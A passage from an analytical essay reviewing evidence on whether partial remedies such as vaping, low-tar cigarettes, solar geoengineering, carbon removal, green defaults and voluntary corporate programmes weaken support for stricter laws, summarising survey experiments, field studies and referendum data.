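| Britain | Legal; the government announced free starter kits for smokers in 2023 | Plain packs from 2016; in 2025 the House of Commons voted to end sales to anyone born after 2008 |
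| New Zealand | Legal under a 2020 law | A 2022 law to end sales to anyone born after 2008, remove most nicotine and close most outlets; repealed in 2024 |
| Brazil | Illegal to sell since 2009 | Smoke-free indoor public places and almost no advertising since 2014 |
| India | Illegal to sell since 2019 | Large health warnings, but cigarettes and bidis remain on sale |
| Maldives | Illegal since 2024 | The first national ban by year of birth to take effect, in 2025 |

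Britain provides the clearest evidence against displacement. In April 2023 ministers promised vaping kits to a million smokers, and in October the same government proposed gradually ending cigarette sales by raising the legal age every year. The next government, from the other main party, took up the plan and added tighter controls on vaping. Having vapes to offer smokers may even have made it easier to restrict cigarettes.

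New Zealand is harder to interpret. Parliament passed one of the world's strictest tobacco laws two years after it regulated vaping, so permitting e-cigarettes didn't prevent a strict law. A new coalition government repealed the law before its main measures took effect. The incoming finance minister said that revenue from continued cigarette sales would help pay for tax cuts, and ministers also warned of a black market. But they also argued that smoking was already falling (daily smoking had dropped from about 16% of adults in 2011–12 to about 7%) and that vaping would reduce it further. One would expect that argument if vaping were displacing the law, but a government that wanted the revenue might have repealed it anyway.

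Australia, the closest comparison, restricted vape sales to pharmacies in 2024 and has kept plain packaging and very high tobacco taxes, but it has not banned tobacco sales to people born after a certain year. Across these countries, the parties in power and the strength of the tobacco lobby seem to matter at least as much as the legal status of vaping. Five or six countries are too few to detect a modest effect.

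### Why low tar went wrong

Low-tar cigarettes did so much damage as a partial fix because *f*, the share of harm they removed, was close to zero for most people who switched. They therefore did almost nothing to make up for any loss of quitting or regulation. Clean needles probably prevent HIV, and e-cigarettes help some smokers quit, so these fixes have benefits to weigh against any quitting or regulation they displace. If Packham is right about overdoses, needle exchanges without treatment or naloxone would be more like low-tar cigarettes, even though nobody promoted them dishonestly.

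The failure of low-tar cigarettes lasted longer because of their promoters' motives. Tobacco companies earned money from every smoker who switched instead of quitting, so they had a reason to keep quiet about evidence of compensation. A needle exchange earns nothing when a client keeps injecting. E-cigarette companies are in between, because they profit when a smoker switches but also when a teenager starts, and a tobacco company that sells both products can gain from people who use both. These companies also have the motive to pre-empt regulation that economists describe.

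Independent tests can still mislead if they measure the wrong thing. The FTC's machine test was a government standard, and the agency ran it in its own laboratory for twenty years before leaving the work to the industry's laboratory. The test accurately measured what a machine inhaled, but companies could design cigarettes to do well on it. Trials of e-cigarettes measure whether people have stopped smoking, often confirmed by a breath test, and studies of needle exchange count infections and deaths. Those outcomes are much harder to manipulate. Similar studies of smokers in the 1970s, if companies had been unable to withhold the results, would probably have shown decades earlier that low-tar cigarettes were no safer.

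## Geoengineering, carbon removal and public opinion

Tobacco companies advertised low-tar cigarettes for decades, but most people have never heard of solar geoengineering. In surveys, only 15 to 25% say they have, as the psychologist Kaitlin Raimi explained in Resources for the Future's *Nature vs Unnature*, and even that is probably too high because people tend to overstate what they know. Researchers can therefore be the first to tell someone about the technology, and then test whether learning about it reduces that person's support for emissions cuts. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a promised fix weakens voters' support for a stringent policy.

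### How the experiments work

A typical study recruits one or two thousand people online and randomly divides them into groups. One group reads a few paragraphs about solar geoengineering or carbon removal, and a control group doesn't. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups are random, the text probably caused any difference between their answers that is too large to be due to chance.

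Researchers measure several outcomes, which provide evidence about different effects. Support for a carbon tax comes closest to measuring policy displacement, while donations to a climate charity and purchases of carbon offsets measure private effort. Other studies measure how worried people are. Kahan's *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* found that people who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group. A letter in *Issues in Science and Technology* argued that an American result of this kind shouldn't count as evidence against moral hazard, because the participants had just heard about a remedy that wouldn't restrict their own emissions.

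The choice of control group also matters. If the control group reads nothing, the group that reads about the new technology might answer differently just because its members have been thinking about climate change. Some researchers therefore add a second control group, which reads about climate change but not about the technology.

### Four messages and eight policies

On 30 April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 US residents about stratospheric aerosol injection, the form of solar geoengineering that would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Everyone first read how carbon dioxide warms the planet. One group read nothing more, a second read that cutting emissions is essential, a third read about aerosol injection and its risks, and a fourth read both messages. The text on aerosol injection didn't say whether it should replace emissions cuts or accompany them.

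At the end of the survey, people rated eight policies from 1 to 5:

- an international treaty on emissions
- stricter fuel-efficiency standards
- subsidies for renewable energy
- a carbon tax
- more nuclear power
- energy conservation rules
- cuts in industrial emissions
- subsidies for clean energy research

The researchers averaged the eight ratings and expressed the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

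All the estimated effects on this average were slightly positive, and none was statistically significant. People who read both messages supported the policies by 0.053 standard deviations more than people who read neither (p = 0.099). The 95% confidence interval implied by this estimate and p-value runs from about −0.01 to +0.12, so the two messages together are unlikely to have lowered support noticeably.

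That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading about geoengineering, because the message about emissions cuts may have raised support by itself. But the researchers also compared everyone who had read about aerosol injection with everyone who hadn't, and again found no fall in support.

The average is limited because it mixes stringent policies with subsidies. When the researchers looked at the policies one by one, the aerosol message came closest to clearly affecting support for nuclear power and for encouraging people to use less energy, neither of which burdens polluters the way a carbon tax does.

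The message changed people's beliefs more than their support for policies. Readers agreed more strongly, by 0.195 standard deviations, that failing to cut emissions now would probably mean using unproven and harmful technologies later. They were also less confident, by 0.144 standard deviations, that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. Their confidence should have risen if they had seen aerosol injection as an easy alternative to cutting emissions.

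The clarion call hypothesis predicts these changes in belief, and it also predicts a stronger response from people who were initially complacent. Among people who had said they were at most slightly concerned about global warming, the aerosol message raised policy support by about 0.12 standard deviations. The difference between them and everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it might exist only because people who already support nearly every climate policy can't move much further up the scale.

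### What an equivalence test adds

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose reading about geoengineering lowers support for a carbon tax from 60% to 50%. A survey comparing 50 people who had read about it with 50 who hadn't would find no statistically significant difference more than four times in five.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first decide how small an effect must be for them to ignore it, say less than 5 percentage points in either direction. They then run separate tests to see whether they can rule out a fall of 5 points or more and a rise of 5 points or more. They conclude that the effect is negligible only if they can rule out both. The survey with 50 people in each group would fail, because its margin of error is almost 20 points. With 5,000 in each group, the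 margin would be about 2 points, so an observed fall of 1 point would pass.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, applied this method to 2,284 Americans. They concealed the study's purpose so that participants couldn't adjust their answers to fit it. Everyone read three short texts and answered a quiz question on each. One text was about abortion and another was about gene editing. The third was about solar geoengineering, emissions cuts or racism, depending on the group.

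Participants could earn up to 30 pence from the quiz and give it to one of three charitable funds, including one for climate change. They could also click a link to a climate petition. Finally, they said whether they supported a carbon tax and whether they planned to reduce their own emissions. To encourage honesty, the researchers paid a bonus for answers that were more common than participants had predicted.

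| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about emissions cuts | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate fund | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average gift to the climate fund | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Plans to reduce own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

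The geoengineering group didn't differ significantly from the group that read about racism on any of the five outcomes. Equivalence tests ruled out differences larger than a tight limit for what counted as negligible on three outcomes, and larger than a looser limit on all five. The looser limit was about 5 percentage points for the share of people who donated and about 0.21 points on the five-point scale for the carbon tax.

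Whether a fall of 0.21 points is negligible depends on the politics. It is equivalent to about one person in five moving one step down the scale, which might decide a close referendum. Support for the carbon tax also failed the tighter test, and it had the largest estimated fall of the five outcomes, about 0.08 points (p = 0.083). That fall could easily be due to chance, but the study is still least reassuring about the outcome closest to policy displacement and most reassuring about small private acts.

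Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also found that the geoengineering group had significantly weaker plans to reduce their own emissions than the people who had read about emissions cuts. The researchers don't count this as moral hazard, because the geoengineering group's plans were not significantly weaker than those of the people who had read about racism. That is reasonable if people hear about geoengineering in addition to everything else they hear about the climate. But if an article on geoengineering replaces one on emissions cuts, readers may miss some encouragement to cut their own emissions.

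### Adverts on Facebook

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), Merk and Wagner ran three experiments with a large American environmental group, whose adverts reached about 340,000 Facebook users. Each user saw only one version.

In the first experiment, in June 2018, some adverts asked whether clean technology could help address climate change, and others asked the same about solar geoengineering. About 1.9% of users responded by "liking" the group's page. Describing geoengineering as part of a sensible or rational policy made no significant difference.

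A more aggressive advert accused "Big Oil" of making excuses, and another version called solar geoengineering its latest excuse. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning geoengineering lowered liberals' response by 0.74 percentage points and raised conservatives' by 0.61. Merk and Wagner attribute this to the original advert, which attracted liberals and repelled conservatives, rather than to strong feelings about geoengineering.

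The other two experiments took place in 2019. One advert asked people to support the group's work on reducing emissions. Others made the same request but first described carbon removal or solar geoengineering and warned people not to let it distract them. The table gives the share of users who responded, by political leaning.

| | Emissions cuts only | With carbon removal | With solar geoengineering |
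|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter sign-ups, liberals | 2.06% | 1.32% | 0.89% |
| Newsletter sign-ups, moderates | 1.34% | 0.57% | 0.86% |
| Newsletter sign-ups, conservatives | 0.75% | 0.53% | 0.51% |
| Likes, liberals | 2.70% | 2.60% | 3.07% |
| Likes, moderates | 2.55% | 2.76% | 3.56% |
| Likes, conservatives | 3.32% | 2.69% | 2.86% |

The newsletter sign-up figures are hard to reconcile with the "little effect" in the paper's title. Liberals who saw the solar geoengineering advert were less than half as likely to sign up as those who saw the plain one. Liberals also signed up less when an advert presented either technology as a substitute for emissions cuts. Merk and Wagner say these adverts crowded out engagement with climate action.

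The likes follow a different pattern. Moderates responded significantly more to the solar geoengineering advert than to the plain one, while liberals' response did not change significantly for either technology when the advert warned against distraction. Sign-ups may be the better measure of commitment because they take more effort than clicking "like". But a long advert about an unfamiliar technology may just be a poor way to collect email addresses. Nobody asked these users about climate policy, and those who ignored the newsletter may still support a carbon tax.

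### When support rises or falls

In *The results are in*, Irvine, who researches solar geoengineering, counted 13 studies of how people respond to it. Five found that it increased people's apparent willingness to cut emissions, seven found no significant effect or no evidence of moral hazard, and one found a decrease. Irvine concluded that the fear behind the old taboo on the subject was unfounded. But the count gives a small survey as much weight as a large one and treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

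The first study in the count to find a rise was a real-money experiment that Christine Merk and colleagues reported in 2016. They gave 650 Germans €10 each and later offered them subsidized carbon offsets. According to Irvine, people who had read about stratospheric aerosols spent 15% more on offsets than people who hadn't. This is good evidence against crowding out of private effort, though buying an offset is very different from voting for a law.

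Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote in a referendum on a national carbon tax of $15 a ton, described as costing the average person about $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among people who had read nothing about solar geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had read about it. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.172).

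The estimated rise in support for the tax after reading about geoengineering became 3.5 points and statistically significant (p = 0.040) after an adjustment for other answers, including how effective people thought the tax would be. But people gave some of those answers after reading about geoengineering. If the text changed their opinion of the tax's effectiveness, the adjustment would remove part of the effect being estimated and could bias the rest. The unadjusted comparison is therefore safer, and it is compatible with either a modest rise in support or no change.

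The rise came almost entirely from people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to favour regulating markets. Support among egalitarians rose from 79.8% to 86.1%, while among people who prefer social hierarchy it stayed at about 46%. But in the April 2024 survey, the effect was if anything slightly negative among liberals and positive among others. Because the pattern differs between the two studies, at least one of the results may well be due to chance.

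In an experiment published in 2019, Raimi and colleagues gave Americans one of three descriptions of solar geoengineering. One called it a "great" solution that would leave people with little else to do about global warming. People who read this worried less about climate change and became less supportive of policies to cut emissions. A moderate description, in which geoengineering would deal with only part of the problem, had no significant effect.

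The third description made geoengineering sound disastrous. Any clarion call effect should have been strongest here, but support for emissions cuts did not rise significantly. The description made geoengineering seem riskier, and people who considered it riskier tended to support emissions policy less. The experiment also did not reproduce Kahan's finding that news of geoengineering narrows the political divide over whether climate change is real, because conservatives remained as sceptical as before.

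The results for both the "great solution" and the moderate descriptions make sense if people mostly believe what they are told about something new. Someone who hears that geoengineering will nearly solve the problem has a reason to want fewer emissions cuts, while someone who hears that it will solve part of the problem has much less reason to. The mistake would then be in the description, not the reader's reasoning. If so, describing geoengineering more accurately should prevent much of the drop in voters' support for emissions cuts.

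### Carbon removal

Carbon removal is less frightening than spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, so it should be less likely to alarm people into supporting emissions cuts. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 Americans and found that those who learned about certain methods of carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for policies to cut emissions.

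The researchers describe this as an indirect effect, which is weaker evidence than an overall fall in support. Suppose that reading about carbon removal lowers support by 2 points because people feel less threatened, but raises it by 2 points because the problem now seems solvable. The indirect effect through threat would be real, but overall support wouldn't change. The evidence is also limited because the study randomized who read about carbon removal but not how threatened people felt, so the link between threat and policy support depends on a correlation.

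The same four researchers later ran two more experiments on carbon removal. In the second, participants read about carbon removal, the effects of climate change such as floods and heat waves, both, or neither. Ford School of Public Policy's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) reports that any moral hazard was very small or absent, depending on the design. It quotes one of the four, Sol Hart, advising communicators not to be "overly concerned" about it. This more cautious conclusion from the team that first found the effect deserves more weight than the 2017 result alone.

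Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, instead asked 1,488 American adults whether they expect carbon removal to displace other climate action. They generally did not, and expected policies that support carbon removal to reduce the country's use of fossil fuels and increase its use of renewable energy. Scott-Buechler concludes that if political elites are subject to moral hazard, the public shows little awareness of it.

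This suggests that voters want carbon removal in addition to emissions cuts. But if people assume that a carbon removal law will reduce fossil fuel use, they may see no reason to object when a government passes it and lets a stricter law lapse. They also seem to overestimate what carbon removal does. Cleaner air was the second most common benefit that respondents mentioned, although most methods of carbon removal can't provide it. Markusson and colleagues' theory of mitigation deterrence starts from this kind of overestimate.

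### Games with real money

Survey answers have no direct consequences for the people who give them. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) instead used a game in which choices had consequences for the players, 120 students who earned about $21 each on average. In every round, three players each received 100 units of play money and decided how much to invest in protecting their group from a loss. The investment represented emissions cuts. Each player would have done best by leaving the investing to the others.

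After five rounds, some players gained a second option, which represented solar geoengineering. It was free and could prevent part of any remaining loss, but too much of it did harm. Players differed in how much they wanted. Whoever chose the highest level imposed it on the other two.

Players invested an average of about 48 units in the first five rounds, whether or not they would later have the geoengineering option. In the remaining rounds, they invested an average of about 33 units without the option and 41 with it. Investment usually declines as people repeat such games, so the option appears to have slowed the decline.

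The rules of the game help explain why. The player who wanted the most geoengineering usually got it, and the average level was about 25% higher than was best for the group. The other players could protect themselves by investing more in emissions cuts, which reduced the need for geoengineering. One country might plausibly react to another's plans in this way. The game is a poorer model of voters, who have no such direct influence, and it included no player who profited from delay.

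In another climate game, published in 2022, Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline assigned some players to be citizens and others to be policymakers. As Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo summarize the results, citizens showed no moral hazard, but policymakers to some extent expected them to. That expectation made policymakers less willing to use geoengineering, so they could withhold it over a reaction that would not have occurred.

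### From one message to a campaign

In most of these experiments, people read one short text, usually written to be balanced, and answered questions soon afterwards. A company that wanted to delay a carbon tax would instead repeat a one-sided message for years, probably one resembling Raimi's "great solution" text, the one that lowered support. Opponents would respond, so the campaign's effect would depend on which side people heard more often and whom they trusted.

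Public support for these technologies may depend more on trust in the source than on wording. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) tested several descriptions of solar geoengineering on 2,000 American voters and attributed them to different political sources. Voters' support depended much more on whether the source belonged to their own party than on how the source described the technology. The experiment didn't measure support for emissions cuts. In Scott-Buechler's survey, an endorsement from an environmental group raised support for a carbon removal policy, and one from a fossil fuel company lowered it.

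Opinions may also change as the subject becomes political. Raimi told Resources for the Future in late 2025 that American politicians, mostly Republicans, were proposing a growing number of bans on solar geoengineering, many of them linked to conspiracy theories about the government causing hurricanes. Voters who first hear of the technology in that context may react differently from people who read a neutral paragraph in a survey. Their reaction could change again if a government started cooling the planet, because they would then be judging a working fix rather than a promised one.

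The largest gap is the lack of evidence on people with power. None of the experiments described here tested ministers, lobbyists or company executives. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which laypeople showed moral hazard and climate engineering experts did not, but experts don't pass laws. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want" (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024).

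## Easy policies, voluntary programmes and support for strict laws

In the geoengineering experiments, people read about a remedy and then said what they thought of a carbon tax, but nobody offered them the remedy in place of the tax. Other experiments have let people choose between an easy policy and a strict one, or told them that firms are already dealing with a problem. These come closer to testing policy displacement, and several found it.

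### A green default and a carbon tax

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, a founder of the nudge approach, pointed out that critics who accused nudges of displacing stronger policies had cited only a newspaper op-ed. George Loewenstein had co-written the op-ed. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall that Thaler's remark prompted them to look for evidence. They published six experiments in 2019.

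For the first, they recruited 201 Americans online. Everyone read about and rated a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a default that would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants then imagined they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, while the others could pass the tax, the default, both or neither. In the first group 70% passed the tax, compared with 55% in the second, including those who passed both.

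Both groups had read about the default, so knowing about it can't explain the difference. The second group could also have chosen both the default and the tax. Some people apparently preferred the tax to nothing but no longer wanted it once they could have something easier.

The researchers made similar comparisons in later experiments. In some, they made the tax sound more painful by pointing out that it would raise the price of heating, transport and other goods. In others, they asked people to decide on one policy before reading about the other.

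| Comparison | Support for the tax without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| Repeat with the same wording | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| Repeat with a painful tax | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| Painful tax, green default | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
| Painful tax, pension default | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
| General public, default first | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
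| Policy-school alumni, default first | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| Last experiment, default first | 70% | 60% | 0.064 |

The direct repeat had twice as many people in each group but found a fall of only about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The first estimate of 15 points was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 29, so it deserves little weight. But support fell in every comparison that involved the green default. The researchers' combined estimate is a fall of 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.37, or roughly 14 percentage points at these levels of support. A fall of that size would end majority support for a tax that 60% of people initially backed, but not for one that 70% backed.

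### Ruling out simpler explanations

A default reduced support for the carbon tax only when both policies addressed the same problem. Some participants could pass automatic pension enrolment for workers alongside the tax, and their support for the tax stayed at 44%. It should have fallen if people were reluctant to pass two policies at once.

About 86% of the general public supported the default whichever policy they considered first, which suggests that people don't lose interest after approving any policy. If they did, support for the default would have been lower among those who approved the tax first. Support for the tax fell even when people read about both policies before deciding on either. In that case, 45% supported it, close to the 43% among those who decided on the default first.

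The effect also appears outside climate policy. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was 59% among people who considered it first and 41% among those who first considered automatic enrolment in a workplace plan.

The alumni provide some evidence about people with power, which the geoengineering experiments lack. The researchers emailed 4,455 former students of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half of the respondents said they influenced public policy in their current job or had done so in an earlier one. Considering the default first lowered the alumni's support for the carbon tax by about as much as it lowered the general public's. For pensions, the fall was 10 points and not quite statistically significant. But the alumni were answering a survey, with no lobbyists, budget or voters to worry about.

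### Disclosing a small effect

Participants generally thought the green default would reduce emissions at least as much as the tax, and even the alumni made this mistake. In their last experiment, with 757 people, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tried to correct it by telling some participants that green defaults had shifted only a fraction of the population to green energy, that household electricity causes a small share of emissions, and that the policy would therefore do very little.

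Among people who considered the default first, 60% supported the tax without this information and 72% with it (p = 0.024), about the same as the 70% among people who considered the tax first. This matches the displacement view's prediction that correcting an exaggerated idea of a fix should restore most of the lost support. Support for the default itself hardly changed, at 82% without the information and 79% with it, so people were still willing to pass a cheap policy that did only a little good.

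Another group learned that governments could use the revenue from a carbon tax to cut other taxes, and 73% of them supported the tax. This is weaker evidence that information can prevent displacement, because the researchers didn't give the same information to anyone who considered the tax first. It may simply have made the tax more popular. The disclosure about the default may also have worked partly by making the tax more popular, since people who learn that household electricity is a small part of the problem have a reason to want a policy that covers the rest.

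Misjudgement also can't be the whole explanation, because the default reduced support for the tax even among people who knew that the tax was more effective. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggest that people want to avoid a painful policy, so they tend to exaggerate what an easy one can do. A plain statement of what the easy policy can do, given when people are deciding, makes it harder to exaggerate. But a firm that wants to avoid the tax has no reason to provide this statement, so someone else would have to.

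### When a whole industry volunteers

Firms can also offer the easier option themselves, by promising to restrain their own behaviour. Economic models of pre-emption assume that campaigners will stop pressing for a law once firms have done enough. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether people who demand environmental laws respond this way. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation group. The issues included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

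Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, but the effect depended on how many companies took part. In a 2017 draft, the researchers reported an effect only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. In the published version, they make the slightly more cautious claim that the effects were strongest when every company had joined.

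A voluntary programme weakens the case for a law more when most of the industry has joined. If a third of companies carry on as before, a law would still change what they do, and the companies that volunteered may want it to bind their competitors. Once every company has joined, a law can only demand more of firms that are already doing something. A trade association that makes a programme compulsory for its members, as the chemical industry's did with Responsible Care, is therefore better placed to prevent a law than one famous company acting alone.

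The results for activists and officials may matter more than those for voters, because activists start campaigns and officials write rules. Malhotra, in an article for Stanford GSB (2019), describes voluntary action as a signal to all three groups that firms are trying to solve a problem themselves and that onerous rules are unnecessary. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, found a similar effect on the public in a different area of law.

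### When one firm makes a law look feasible

A company's voluntary change could either weaken or strengthen support for a law. Suppose McDonald's stops selling eggs from caged hens, an example from the American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*. A customer might conclude that companies are dealing with the problem and no law is needed. But a customer who had never thought about caged hens before might now think that every company should stop selling their eggs.

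Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested these two possibilities in two studies. They found that announcing changes in corporate practice can increase support for laws that require the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a proposed law to the public.

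These results don't necessarily contradict those of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies already did voluntarily, so those companies had shown that the laws were practical. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme. A supermarket that sells only cage-free eggs makes a ban on cages look affordable, but it doesn't show that the country could manage without eggs.

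Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested real corporate pledges on more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the American population. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for such corporate efforts.) They cite earlier work in which individual firms' commitments moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives.

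In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Some also read that the company supported a bottle bill or that it opposed one, both of which were true in different places. The pledges had no significant effect on support for the bill. They made people see the company as more moral and credible, but did not make it noticeably better at persuading people for or against the bill.

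For the second study, the researchers chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because people were more likely to change their minds about them. Few people have firm opinions on these insecticides, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, with supporting material from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They then considered a complete ban, a ban on lawn and garden use, and a labelling rule.

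Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read the material than among people who hadn't, and it rose by about 5 points among the same people after they read it. The researchers also found signs of two opposing effects. Participants who read about Walmart thought it less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought so tended to support the rules more. But those participants were also more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that tended to support the rules less. If both effects are real, the small overall change could be the difference between two larger ones, and which is larger might depend on the company or campaign.

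Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of action by an entire industry. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop. A large effect on ordinary voters is therefore doubtful. The replication leaves open whether the original results for activists and officials would hold up, and those groups have more influence over whether a law gets started. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies reveal little about firms that lobby regulators directly, or about activists who give up on legislation to campaign against individual companies.

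### Feeling that one has done enough

People's own actions may also lower their support for a law. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan encouraged everyone to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Kubota (2017) reported in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that those who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They were also more likely to say that individual action mattered more than government action.

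Werfel assigned the checklists at random, so the two groups had presumably saved about the same amount of energy. The checklist only reminded people of what they had already done. The experiment therefore shows that drawing attention to personal effort can lower support for a tax, but it does not show that Japan's energy-saving campaign lowered support.

Werfel attributes the drop in support for the tax to people feeling they had made enough progress. Two results fit this explanation. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect, and in a follow-up survey of about 200 people, those who ticked the most boxes turned furthest against government action, though they may have differed from the others in many ways. The explanation fits less well with the finding that people who ticked a box to say recycling was important became 15% less likely to support the tax, because agreeing that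 recycling matters is not progress. Werfel also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from a survey experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. This lowered their support for national climate policy but was less likely to affect their support for biodiversity policy. As with the pension default, an easy measure seems to reduce support mainly for strict policies on the same problem.

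Sparkman, Attari and Weber, in *Moderating spillover* (2021), found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. Many people may have seen Werfel's tax that way. A ban on an insecticide mostly burdens manufacturers and farmers, so personal complacency may do less to reduce support for it.

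Support for regulation also depends on how people think about what they have already done. Participants in one of Sparkman and colleagues' tests became less supportive of a carbon tax after recalling what they had done for the environment, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, when they considered how those actions reflected their values. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards limiting climate change. A household that thinks of insulating its loft as its fair share, rather than as a first step, may see no reason to want a carbon tax as well.

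### The argument over individual remedies

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) use findings like these to criticise behavioural science in general. An "i-frame" remedy tries to change what individuals do within a system, while an "s-frame" remedy changes the system, for example through a tax or a ban. They want researchers to count any harm to systemic reform against i-frame remedies, in addition to their "disappointingly modest" results.

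The Communication Initiative's *The I-Frame and the S-Frame* reports that companies have spent billions of dollars promoting individual remedies "in the belief that such interventions will fail". This is good evidence of what companies want, but weaker evidence that the spending works, since companies may overestimate the effect of their publicity.

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) offer experimental support in *Costly Distractions*, but Chater and Loewenstein are both co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. The paper argues that individual and systemic remedies compete for limited attention. In two experiments with 1,800 people, participants read about either individual or systemic policies on climate change, retirement saving or public health. Those who read about individual policies, such as awareness campaigns, proposed more policies aimed at individuals and were more likely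 to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organization that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, did not find this effect in Iran or Australia. Participants rated the effectiveness of several climate measures, and the researchers varied the mix of individual measures (lifestyle changes) and systemic ones (government policies). In the second of two experiments, with 624 Australians from the general public, some people saw only individual measures, some saw only systemic ones, and others took a science quiz. Neither support for systemic policy nor views on how far governments were responsible differed significantly between the groups.

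The first experiment, with 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, had only about an even chance in each country of detecting an effect as large as the one in the green default experiments. The second had roughly a four-in-five chance, so its null result deserves more weight. However, participants in the second experiment who said they encountered more individual measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less, though this is only a correlation.

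Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Hagmann and colleagues may have found an effect because their participants had to think up policies before saying who was responsible. Someone who has just read about eight awareness campaigns will probably think of another one. Ghasemi and colleagues also object to the division between individual and systemic remedies, because many real policies combine the two. Requiring electricity companies to enrol customers in green plans, for example, is a nudge to the customers but a binding rule for the companies. Treating the two kinds of remedy as competing might even encourage people to think they must choose between them.

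### A choice before a real referendum

The strongest evidence against displacement among voters comes from Switzerland, which voted in June 2023 on a climate law that set a goal of net zero emissions by 2050. Voters had narrowly rejected an earlier climate law in 2021, so the result was far from certain. *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted a few weeks before the vote with a representative sample of 2,051 people.

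Each participant chose which of two real funds to invest 1,000 Swiss francs in, and the researchers made the investment for ten people picked at random. They told half the participants that one was a climate fund. In that group 76% chose it, compared with 30% of those who saw only ordinary financial information. Everyone then read the main arguments for and against the law and could give part of any payout to either campaign.

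Heeb and colleagues found no evidence that the climate fund displaced support for the law. People who knew about the fund gave slightly more on average to the campaign in favour than people who did not, 35.1 francs against 31.2 after subtracting donations to the opposing side, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also no less likely to say they would vote for the law, and the study found no hidden effect on swing voters. The law passed with 59% of the vote.

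This test had advantages over the American ones, because the law was real and people could give up money for it. But the campaign was already intense, with about twice as many newspaper articles on climate change in May as in an average month. People who had heard the arguments for weeks were probably harder to influence than Americans who had just read about a hypothetical tax.

### Choosing a remedy or hearing about one

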